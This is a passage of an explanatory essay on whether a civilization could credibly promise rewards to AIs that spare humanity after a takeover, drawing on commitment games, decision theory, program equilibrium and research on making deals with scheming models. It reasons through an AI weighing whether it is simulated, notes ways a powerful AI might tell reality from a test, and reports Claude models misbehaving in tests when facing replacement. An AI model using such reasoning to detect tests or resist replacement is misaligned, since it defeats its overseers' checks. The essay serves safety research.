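The other side may see a commitment imperfectly, rather than fully or not at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the other side sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. In his example, a leader and then a follower each choose S or C. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, reproduces the payoffs, listing the leader's first in each pair.

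| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The civilization's problem has the same structure. The civilization is the leader, for which S means honoring the policy and C means keeping the planets. The AI is the follower, for which S means sparing the humans and C means taking everything. The civilization is better off keeping its planets whatever the AI does. But it would gain even more if the AI spared the humans, and the AI wants to spare them only if the civilization will honor the policy.

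Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more by playing C than by playing S. If they move at the same time, the leader therefore plays C, the follower does best to play C too, and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader should play S. The follower then plays S as well, because it gives her 2 and C would give her 1, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose that the follower sees the leader's true move 99 times out of 100 and the wrong one otherwise. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. In such an equilibrium, the follower would expect S before she looked, so if she saw C, she would assume that the signal was wrong and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C without affecting her choice, and get 6 instead of 5. There is an equilibrium in which the leader always plays C. The follower ignores any sign of S and plays C, and neither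 of them has a reason to change. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and the leader gets 4 in it, just as if he had not moved first.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in reply that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. When the noise is small, one of these is always close to the outcome with perfect observation. In Bagwell's example, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. If the follower sees C, the signal is equally likely to be right or wrong, so both moves are equally good for her, and she plays S about 49 percent of the time. If she sees S, she always plays S. These responses make both moves equally good for the leader, and he gets about 4.99. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved a related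 result for games with more players. Except when the payoffs are related in special ways, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when a little noise is added.

This reply works only if the signal is accurate enough. Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and getting the follower to switch from C to S raises it by 2. So S is worthwhile for him only if it raises the probability that she plays S by at least one half. If the signal is right with probability *a*, where *a* is at least one half, his choice can change the probability that she plays S by at most 2*a* − 1. So *a* must be at least 3/4, which is also the threshold Turocy finds by computer. The table shows the best equilibrium for the leader at several levels of accuracy.

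| Chance that the signal is right | How often the leader plays S | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Always | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 4.50 |
| 50% | Never | 4 |

The AI in a lost world can't learn whether the civilization will pay if its evidence is the same either way. That evidence is no more informative than a signal that is right half the time. Randomizing can make a commitment effective only if others can observe the commitment at least imperfectly.

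In experiments, people act on noisy signals more readily than Bagwell's argument implies. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a similar game for money. When the signal was 99 percent accurate, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. At 90 percent accuracy, 7 of 20 played S in the first round and 14 did in the fifth. Most followers believed the signal they saw, and the leaders noticed this and took advantage of it. Followers who saw S responded with C in only 16 of 212 cases. But these students had signals that were nearly always right and several rounds to learn how others would respond, and an AI in a lost world has neither.

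Even a perfect signal may be useless if observing it slightly lowers the follower's payoff. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, this small loss can have the same effect on fully rational players as making the leader's move invisible. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to accept the loss in order to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to play S. As with noise, commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Models of security patrols usually let the defender commit to a random schedule. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) notes the justification that attackers can watch the patrols repeatedly and learn the pattern. If they couldn't, it would be more natural to treat the two sides as moving at the same time.

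### Hidden commitments that have another purpose

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a chain store might be tough because it had bound itself in advance. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found that a store wouldn't choose to bind itself if rivals couldn't see the commitment.

Suppose a store has secretly committed itself to fight rivals in some towns, and consider the last of those towns. Every later rival will enter anyway, so an ordinary store would gain nothing by fighting here and would give way. Until now an ordinary store would have copied the committed one, so the rival has learned nothing about which kind it faces. It still thinks a commitment unlikely, so it enters. The committed store must then fight without deterring anyone, and would have done better to leave this town out of its plan. Backward induction then removes the other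 towns from the plan too. Adolph and Wolfstetter get the same result when rivals see the commitment with slight noise, but their model excludes random commitments, which might preserve some of the value of committing, as in Bagwell's game.

This bears on *t*, the probability the AI assigns to its simulators being the kind who would pay in any case. The possibility that some civilizations might secretly bind themselves in order to influence the AI gives it little reason to raise *t*, because those civilizations could also see that a secret commitment would not influence it.

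A hidden contract can still affect outsiders if the parties had some other reason to sign it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks whether an employer's contract with an agent can commit the agent in dealings with people who can't see it. He argues that it can't if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the agent and sharing risk, and that the employer and agent have the same preferences about income and effort. But these conditions usually fail, and then terms that an employer adopts only to motivate the agent or share risk may also make a commitment credible. Suppose a company pays its salespeople by commission because it can't watch them. A competitor that has never seen their contracts can still work out that they will fight hard for every customer, because the company had a reason to pay commission that was unrelated to competitors.

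*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which someone benefits from delegating a decision even though outsiders can't see the arrangement. Whether they benefit depends on such things as whether the delegate has incentives or just instructions, whether the situation may recur, and how likely outsiders are to find out. A civilization could similarly put an institution in charge of rewarding simulated AIs and give its staff a personal interest in delivering the rewards. But an AI in a lost world would have little reason to expect such an institution if influencing lost worlds were the only reason to set one up.

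A person's character can also work as a commitment. People may avoid provoking someone with a vengeful temper, even if revenge would hurt that person too. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied what happens when preferences spread according to the material success they bring. They found that if nobody can see anyone else's preferences, behavior can be stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. Strangers will still be more careful if vengeful people are common. But this caution protects everyone equally, while only vengeful people are harmed by taking revenge, so the trait tends to die out if they often have to act on it. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a tiny chance of detecting other people's preferences can destabilize some inefficient outcomes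 that would be stable if detection were impossible.

### Whether honoring makes any difference

So a hidden commitment can influence an AI only if the AI already expects it. The expectation alone might produce that influence, whether or not anyone honors the commitment.

Suppose two civilizations have the same human past and make the same announcement. One binds itself and gives ten planets to every simulated AI that behaves, while the other gives nothing. An AI in a lost world has the same evidence about both. If it puts its chance of being simulated at 0.1 and sets *h* at 0.95, it spares Earth whichever civilization is the real one, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.9. If it sets *h* at 0.5, it doesn't spare Earth in either case. The honest civilization therefore gives away planets but saves no more people than the dishonest one.

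The AI can make this comparison too, so it will keep expecting payment only if it believes the civilization has some motive besides influencing lost worlds, such as a dislike of breaking promises. Its confidence then depends on its evidence of that motive.

Honoring still matters to whether the AI's trust is justified, because an AI with good judgment will set *h* high only if civilizations like this one usually pay. If humans were honest before the takeover, that might explain both why an AI trusts their descendants and why the descendants deserve it. But in that case, according to causal decision theory, a civilization that paid in order to be trusted would be making the same mistake as someone who gives up smoking to avoid a cancer caused by a lesion rather than by smoking.

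A commitment made before anyone knows whether humans will keep control is easier to see, because it is in the past of both won and lost worlds. An AI in a lost world could read the law or contract meant to bind the winners, but it couldn't tell whether they would find a way out. Schelling warns that even the house buyer's bet may fail, because the seller can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer. A civilization that controls everything in its own world might be able to release itself without paying anyone.

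The comparison between the two civilizations also assumes that a civilization's decision can change while the AI's expectation stays the same. This assumption fails if the AI arrives at *h* by accurately predicting the decision, because the AI would then expect a civilization that was going to keep its planets to keep them.

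## What an AI could infer about a civilization it has never met

An AI in a lost world can't see the civilization that might be simulating it, but it can see people very like that civilization's ancestors. Won and lost worlds share a past, and much the same people live in both until the takeover. The AI can read what these people wrote, look up how they treated those in their power, and see how they treat AIs. From this it can estimate how likely the simulating civilization would be to hand over planets when nobody is watching.

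### Promises to those without power

Human history would give the AI reasons to doubt that simulators would keep their promises. European colonizers broke some of their treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and many people who rose to power betrayed the backers they no longer needed. Both examples come from *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the website If Anyone Builds It, which mainly argues that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to keep a deal it made with humans while it was weak. Simulators would have much the same advantage over a defeated AI, which could not retaliate if they kept the planets for themselves.

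The essay also explains why people so often keep their word. A reputation for honesty is valuable among people who will deal with each other again, but its benefits lie far in the future. An instinctive dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve than genes that make people honest only when their reputation is at stake. So people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them, and a few would rather die than lose their honor. A selfish civilization with a hidden record has no reason to pay, but one whose members had inherited this instinct might pay anyway. An AI that expected its simulators to have the instinct would raise *t*, the probability that they are the kind who would pay in any case.

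The AI doesn't need to think well of humans in general. Matolcsi hopes that a small number of people who lived through the arrival of advanced AI could provide all the resources for the scheme from their own share of the universe. People who never meant to keep the promise would also have less reason to build these simulations, since building none is the easiest way to break it. So if the AI is in a simulation, its simulators are more likely to honor such a promise than a randomly chosen civilization. This inference is weaker because some simulators might build the same worlds only for research, without having promised anything.

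An AI trained on human writing also has a detailed model of what people value. Matolcsi thinks it could use this model to work out what its simulators want, much as it learned in training to predict which behavior people would reward. Predicting whether they would keep their side of the trade is harder. Someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible would see ten planets as room for billions of happy people, and Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal by that standard. An AI with a good model of human values would know about this reason to keep the planets as well as people's dislike of breaking promises.

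### What a pledge is worth

Matolcsi published his proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that some humans would want to carry it out. Nelson had made a similar pledge in November 2007, the Open Promise, to keep whichever promise a friendly AI later judged best. Besides its ceiling on resources, the pledge required that committing to the promise unseen had improved humanity's prospects by at least a hundred-thousandth, for example by cutting the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 percent to less than 49.9995 percent. If no promise qualified, Nelson would owe nothing. The pledge also didn't require anyone to do anything they considered blatantly unethical.

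The low ceiling makes the Open Promise easy to keep, but the people who would have to fulfill it can largely decide what it means. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a later entry on Nelson's blog, warns of a "credibility gap". Future people might not want to follow through, or they might interpret a vague promise in whatever way was most convenient. The entry also considers the opposite case, in which a friendly AI would run the simulations whatever anyone had promised. In both cases the pledge has no effect on what happens later, but it could still be evidence of it if people who make such pledges tend to have descendants who keep them.

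Suppose the AI considers 1,000 civilizations with a past like the one it sees, and thinks that 50 of them, or 5 percent, would honor the policy. Suppose also that 90 percent of those 50 publish a pledge beforehand, but only 30 percent of the other 950 do. Then 45 of the civilizations that would honor the policy publish a pledge, as do 285 of the others. An AI that finds a pledge should set *h* at 45 out of 330, or about 14 percent. Civilizations that would honor the policy are three times as likely to publish a pledge as those that wouldn't, so finding one multiplies the odds that the policy will be honored by this *likelihood ratio* of 3, from 1:19 to 3:19.

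In the running example, an AI that puts its chance of being in a simulation (*p*) at 0.5 needs an *h* above 0.1 to spare Earth. The pledge raises *h* from 0.05 to 0.14, so it leads this AI to spare Earth. An AI with *p* = 0.1 needs an *h* above 0.9, so the pledge does not change its decision. The table shows the effect of stronger and weaker evidence when *h* starts at 0.05.

| Likelihood ratio | Honor rate afterward | AI spares Earth if *p* is above |
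|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 42% |
| 10 | 34% | 22% |
| 100 | 84% | 11% |

To raise *h* above 90 percent, the evidence would have to be more than 171 times as likely from a civilization that pays as from one that does not. Several pledges can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise *h* to 59 percent. If a thousand people copy a pledge from one another, the copies add little evidence to the first pledge.

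Even a ratio of 3 may be too high. A pledge on a blog takes almost no effort to publish, and a civilization that is going to keep its planets would gain as much as an honest one if the AI believed it. If 85 percent of such civilizations published a pledge, the ratio would fall to 1.06, and *h* would rise only from 5 percent to 5.3. The MIRI essay makes a similar point about used-car salesmen. A buyer who can't tell a working car from a broken one learns nothing from a salesman's assurances, because dishonest salesmen give the same ones.

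A pledge is better evidence if it requires a bigger sacrifice from people who don't mean to keep it than from people who do. Someone who puts money in a trust that can only pay AIs gives up little if she was going to pay them anyway, and a lot if she wasn't. Expense alone isn't enough, because a lavish signing ceremony would cost honest and dishonest people the same, and both would have the same reason to hold one.

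Pledges that are easy to make may still be some evidence, because people don't always calculate what they will gain before they write. Matolcsi had no planets to protect in 2024. He asked readers to point out flaws in his plan and promised to announce within two weeks whether he still stood by it, which is some evidence that he meant it. But the ratio depends on what the eventual owners of the planets do, and they may not feel bound by what he wrote.

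### What researchers and companies have promised AIs

Some people are now trying to give AIs better reasons for trust. They are mostly thinking of AIs too weak to take over, but an AI in a lost world could read about how these people behaved.

In *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025), Lukas Finnveden points out that an AI would be reasonable to distrust an offer from humans, because they control what it sees and regularly test it on made-up scenarios. He proposes three rules for AI companies. First, they would never stage fake versions of situations in which they might want to make an AI a genuine offer, such as paying it to reveal that its goals differ from theirs. Second, they would choose a string of characters, the "honesty string", and never lie to an AI in a prompt that contains it. Third, they would compensate AIs that lost out by helping humans, especially if humans had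 deceived them.

Finnveden acknowledges that compensation would have to be limited. If an AI gave up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world, no company could give it 80 percent of all future resources. He also doubts that deals would help much against an AI whose takeover was very likely to succeed, and in a world humanity has lost, the AI has already taken over. Simulation deterrence avoids this difficulty because the AI would have to give up only Earth.

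*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, works out Finnveden's idea for an imaginary company called MAGMA. MAGMA would mark certain statements with "honesty tags" and never deliberately lie between the tags, with two exceptions. The text used for a model's initial training might contain the tags alongside false statements, and MAGMA might test some models on false tagged statements after training them to expect this. Only designated staff could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report. MAGMA "intends" to compensate AIs that suffer by helping it, but makes no firm commitment. Forethought offers the policy as a rough draft after a few days' thought and is unsure it is the best approach.

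Under the draft, MAGMA would, where practical, include internal records about the policy in its training data, and it would not filter out examples of its own violations. This rule could raise the likelihood ratio considerably. It would hurt a company that meant to cheat, because the company's later AIs would read about the cheating.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes paying an AI that secretly works against its developers but has little chance of taking over. The AI would receive a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent its interests, in return for help such as demonstrating its own misalignment. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The paper suggests that AIs might trust humans more if people showed concern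 for AI welfare and spent real money on setting up ways to pay AIs. Broken promises and research on making AIs believe false facts could reduce that trust.

AIs can't currently enforce such a deal in court. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests that a company sign contracts with several people the AI trusts, who would each promise to spend the payment as the AI wished. Courts could make the company pay these people, but the AI would have to trust them to keep their promise. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that AIs should have contract rights of their own, as corporations already do.

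Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has made promises to its own AIs. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. It made these commitments partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

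By its own account, Anthropic has kept these promises so far and in one case has done more. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 after interviewing it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model. The model had asked for a way to share its reflections, so the company also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models. Its *Model deprecations* page, which now lists Claude Fable 5.2, still includes the commitment to preserve weights, but outsiders cannot easily check that the company has them.

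Anthropic calls keeping the weights a small and low-cost first step, so it is weak evidence about whether people would keep promises that require a real sacrifice. But ten planets would be a tiny share of what a victorious civilization owned. How people treat a powerless AI when kindness requires little sacrifice may therefore be a fairly good guide to whether their descendants would hand over the planets.

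### Whether current models believe the offers

Experiments so far reveal little about whether models expect people to keep such promises. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would stop deceiving the experimenters. In some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time. But the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, so the result doesn't show whether Claude trusted the offer of money or ignored it.

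The researchers did pay. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) quotes an account in which $2,000 went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Claude had suggested, and $1,500 to a fund for animal charities. Finnveden thinks this set a good precedent, although the prompts contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude. He objects to an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide harmful behavior. That experiment put a model in a situation much like a deal, but the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed.

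In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment, and asked each model five times. Twelve never reported any. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported some every time and Gemini 2.0 Flash did once, though what they reported was fairly minor, such as a tendency to make things up. Finlinson and West donated Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to MIRI in a publicly visible transaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked for tests of its own biases, and they ran one, although their time was worth more than its share of the prize.

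Finlinson and West hoped to build a track record that would lead models to trust later offers, and their prompt included the address of a list of past payments. But the models couldn't open the list because their only tool was for writing down their thoughts. During testing, Finlinson and West also told models that nobody would actually pay, but asked them to behave as if the offer were real. The answers were similar. This suggests the prospect of payment mattered little, although the models may have just been playing along.

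Another round of the same bounty did not clarify the results much. *Xodarap's Shortform* reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model to call itself misaligned, and Gemini 2.0 Flash no longer did. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a Manifund funding application, proposes comparing models that are offered money for finding misalignment with models offered nothing, and varying the reward to see whether its size matters.

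### Evidence that someone could have forged

Developers choose most of what an AI sees in training, so they could plant evidence of their own honesty. Forethought acknowledges that a company could fake the public discussion of its honesty policy. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, which will make AIs wary of offers.

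Forgery weakens evidence by making it more common among the dishonest. In the example above, 30 percent of the civilizations that won't pay publish a pledge. Suppose half of the other 70 percent plant a fake one in their AI's training data. An AI would then find a pledge in 65 percent of the civilizations that won't pay, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.4. The pledge would raise *h* only to about 7 percent, which is too low for an AI at *p* = 0.5 to spare Earth.

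Some evidence is harder to forge. Finnveden thinks a capable AI might recognize that a large body of online debate about a company's promises had arisen naturally. An AI that could browse the internet would be harder to fool, though a determined attacker could repeatedly pause it and fake each page it requested. A comment on Nardo's proposal points out that a video call from a well-known person is harder to fake than an email, and adds that evidence of human honesty is spread throughout the training data in ways that are hard to fake.

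An AI in a lost world can also detect forgery more easily than an AI under its developers' control, because after its takeover it can read the developers' private files and question them. That wouldn't expose a forgery by its simulators, who could have invented the files and the developers too. But a forged past, such as a planted record of payments, wouldn't influence AIs in lost worlds, because they see the real past.

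### Making the estimate correct

All this evidence dates from before the takeover, so later payments can't add to it, though they help determine whether the AI's estimate of *h* is right. Similarly, a forecaster working on Monday can't use Tuesday's rain as evidence. But if she often forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain and it rains on only 20 percent of those days, her forecasts are bad.

Of the 330 civilizations that published a pledge, 45 pay, so an AI with good judgment sets *h* at 14 percent. If 200 of them paid, an AI with equally good judgment would set *h* at 61 percent, and it would spare Earth as long as *p* was above about 14 percent. The payments would make the higher estimate correct, even though the AI never sees them. An AI that mistakenly set *h* at 61 percent when only 45 pay would treat its humans just as well, but its trust would be misplaced.

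A pledge can change what the AI believes even if it doesn't change what anyone pays. An actual payment adds to the number of civilizations that pay, but the AI doesn't learn of it. A single civilization also has little effect on the total, since one more payer among the 330 would raise the correct *h* only from 13.6 percent to 13.9.

Running more simulations affects *p* instead. Suppose, as before, that humans have a one in ten chance of winning, and that every won world runs *n* simulations of the AI. With ten planets on offer, the AI spares Earth if

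*n* × *h* > 0.9.

At an honor rate of 5 percent this takes 19 simulations, and at 14 percent it takes 7. More simulations can therefore make up for low trust, but not for a complete lack of it. If no civilization ever honored its promise, an accurate AI would set *h* at zero, and even a million simulations would give it no reason to behave. Extra simulations leave *h* unchanged only if honest and dishonest civilizations add them at the same rate. If dishonest civilizations ran most of the simulations, *h* would fall.

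The AI can't count the simulations or see the payments, so its estimates of *p* and *h* will be accurate only if something connects them to what civilizations do. A shared past is one such connection, but it is weak because it leads the AI to the same estimate for the 45 civilizations that pay and the 285 that don't. To tell them apart, the AI would have to predict each civilization's decision, perhaps by simulating the civilization or proving what it would decide.

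## Reputation through prediction instead of observation

An AI that could predict a civilization's decision would not need to see its track record. It would trust a civilization that was going to hand over the planets and distrust one that was going to keep them, even if neither had simulated anyone yet. A civilization trusted in this way would have a *logical reputation*, which an agent has when others can work out what its reasoning will lead it to do.

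The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take you to the city if you agree to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she is good at telling whether people are lying. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, she is right 99 percent of the time, and dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

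Once you are in the city, causal decision theory recommends keeping the money, because the rescue has already happened. Evidential decision theory also recommends keeping it, because you already know you are safe and paying would only leave you $1,000 poorer. People who know they follow one of these theories can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver notices this and leaves them in the desert.

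Functional decision theory recommends paying. A person who would pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1 percent chance that the driver misjudges them. A person who wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average. With these sums, a person who would pay does better on average as long as the driver is right more than 50.03 percent of the time.

The theory treats the driver's prediction and your later act as two outputs of one computation, like the same sum done on two calculators. Occasional errors weaken this connection but don't remove it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that it is enough for your way of deciding to be an input to the driver's, so she doesn't have to decide the way you do.

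To compare paying with not paying, the theory requires you to imagine your reasoning producing a result that it does not in fact produce, which is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. In its defense, they argue that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people already think about how their choices affect what others predict.

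In simulation deterrence, the civilization is the hitchhiker and the AI in a lost world is the driver. But this driver cannot see the passenger and has met only some of the passenger's ancestors. If she trusts the passenger merely because that family has often been honest, functional decision theory gives the passenger no reason to pay, because the passenger's decision would not affect her estimate. The civilization's decision matters only if the AI reaches its estimate by working through that decision.

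### Smaller games as a history

Prediction might also supply the history that a single encounter lacks. In *Logical Time*, Abram Demski describes a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and makes a different move. Because the real game depends on how the imagined one ended, Demski says that the imagined game comes earlier in *logical time*. Predicting someone means trying to get later in logical time than their decision.

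He concludes that every game is a repeated game. A player can look at similar games that are small enough to work out, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and treat the results as a history.

This could make cooperation possible in a one-off *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, gives the example of two strangers who can each either take $1 or give the other $3. If both take, each gets $1, and if both give, each gets $3. A player who knows about logical time can cooperate in the smallest version of the game and then copy what the other player did in the version before.

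A chain store with a hidden record would again have a reason to fight if its rivals could reconstruct its conduct in this way. An AI in a lost world might likewise imagine a simple civilization with a few planets and little time to think, and ask whether that civilization would reward a simulated AI that had behaved well. The AI could then consider larger civilizations that knew how the smaller ones had acted.

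Demski calls logical time an informal concept, useful for intuition, and asks readers not to take it too seriously. Having a history also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because almost any pattern of play can be stable in a repeated game, including near-constant defection.

The AI will also have trouble predicting the civilization, because the AI is young and small, while the civilization may have had a million years and the resources of several galaxies for thinking. Demski notes that a predictor that comes before the agent it predicts has to give up some accuracy, since any prediction made without running the agent's whole computation may be wrong. A small reasoner can still predict a much larger one well if the larger one settles into a reliable pattern. A civilization that always gives the reward therefore has an advantage over one that reconsiders every case.

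A comment beneath the post describes the example that originally motivated the idea, in which the driver has already caught the hitchhiker lying and the hitchhiker wants a second chance. Repeating his promise won't help. He has to show that he has learned something since he lied, and that he won't change his mind on the way to the city, when he will have plenty of time to think. The commenter also doubts that two agents will always have a reason to imagine the same series of smaller games. If the civilizations the AI imagines are unlike any the real civilization has in mind, the AI will learn little from them.

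### When one player can simulate the other

Game theorists have obtained more definite results by specifying how the prediction works. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let one player pay to simulate another. In their example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble gains $150,000 and she loses all her savings. Alice expects the AI to defect, so she decides not to use it.

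Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, which allows Alice to spend $7,000 on a simulation that reveals what the AI will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble's AI defects only 7 percent of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The AI still defects sometimes because Alice would stop paying for simulations if it never did. The equilibrium in which she walks away also remains, and it is the only kind left if a simulation costs more than $20,000.

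The model assumes that the simulation always predicts the AI's choices correctly, even those the AI makes at random, and that the AI can't react to being simulated. It also assumes that Alice always does what is best for her once she knows the prediction. Kovařík and his coauthors warn that in practice the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it.

Simulation helps here because Alice, who needs reassurance, can simulate Bobble. If Bobble could simulate Alice instead, it would learn whether she was going to trust it, and would take her savings if she was. In simulation deterrence, the AI needs reassurance but the civilization runs the simulations. This lets the civilization choose which AIs to reward, but doesn't give the AIs any reason to expect the reward.

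The AI could try to simulate the civilization. Suppose it has found a pledge and puts the honor rate *h* at 14 percent, as in the earlier example in which 45 of 330 civilizations would honor their pledge. If its probability *p* of being simulated is 0.1, it would not spare Earth on this evidence. If it learned that its simulators would honor the pledge, sparing Earth would gain it 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 planets on average. It has a 14 percent chance of learning this, so a perfect simulation of the civilization is worth about 0.014 planets to it. At *p* = 0.5 it would spare Earth anyway, and a simulation would be worth about 0.43 planets, because the AI could avoid sparing Earth when the civilization would not honor its pledge. Neither gain would justify a full simulation of a civilization that owns galaxies, but either might justify a rough model of how that civilization makes decisions.

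### A repeated game made of simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, the same three researchers, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), imagine two AIs that are about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before they choose, they watch a simulation of themselves playing it together. If the simulated AIs had no simulation to watch, the real AIs would know they were real because they had just watched one, and they would defect.

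The simulated AIs also watch a simulation of themselves, and so on downward. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the device does not run another simulation, which keeps the chain from going on forever. The AIs at the bottom choose first. Each pair above them sees every choice made below and then makes its own. Only the real pair's choices affect the payoffs, which are all that any of the AIs care about.

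Suppose each AI cooperates unless it has seen someone defect. With Oesterheld's payoffs, an AI that has seen no defection but defects anyway gets $4 instead of $3 if it is real. But there is a 99 percent chance that it is simulated, in which case the pairs above it will see it defect and will defect too, and its real counterpart will get $1 instead of $3. Defecting therefore has an expected gain of 1 cent and an expected loss of $1.98. Cooperation is stable as long as the chance of a further simulation is at least one third.

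Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an ordinary repeated game with a 99 percent chance of another round each time. The bottom simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Players in an ordinary repeated game receive a payoff in every round, whereas here only the last round's payoff counts. But a player who doesn't know which round is the last has the same reasons to cooperate in both games. The result doesn't require an unusual decision theory, because a simulated AI's choice affects what the real AIs see.

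The equivalence means that the problems of repeated games also apply here. One AI might force the other to accept an unfair deal, such as letting itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations below is a multiple of ten. If everyone knows exactly how many levels there will be, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma breaks down by backward induction, as deterrence did for the chain store.

The AIs must also be unable to tell whether they are simulated. Kovarik and his coauthors are confident that this is possible for a program that reads a list of numbers and decides how much to donate to a charity. They think it may be much harder to achieve for an agent that interacts extensively with the real world, for instance by logging in to its owner's bank account. Soares expects a powerful AI to recognize reality easily, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation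 inside it. The AI could attempt a calculation that only a huge computer could finish, or make clever trades and see whether the stock market reacted as a real one would.

Even with perfect simulations, the device works only because the real AIs also see the record. Nobody installs such a device in a lost world, so the AI there would have to build its own, which would need to contain a model of the civilization.

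### Programs that read each other's code

In research on *program equilibrium*, each player in a game submits a computer program to decide for them, and the programs can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. Two players who both submit CliqueBot will cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting something else. But as Oesterheld points out, one extra space in either program would make both defect.

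Oesterheld's own program responds to the other program's behavior instead of the text of its code. With a small probability, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two of these programs meet, they create a chain of simulations that ends when one simulated copy cooperates immediately. Every program earlier in the chain then copies that choice. If the probability of cooperating immediately is 1 percent, the chain is about 100 programs long on average, and a program that always defects can take advantage of Oesterheld's only 1 percent of the time.

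The method works less well in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) explains that a program with two opponents would have to simulate both, and each simulation would start almost two more on average, so the process might never end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of simulations. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then you can prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so such a proof exists, and both programs find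 it even if they are written in different programming languages.

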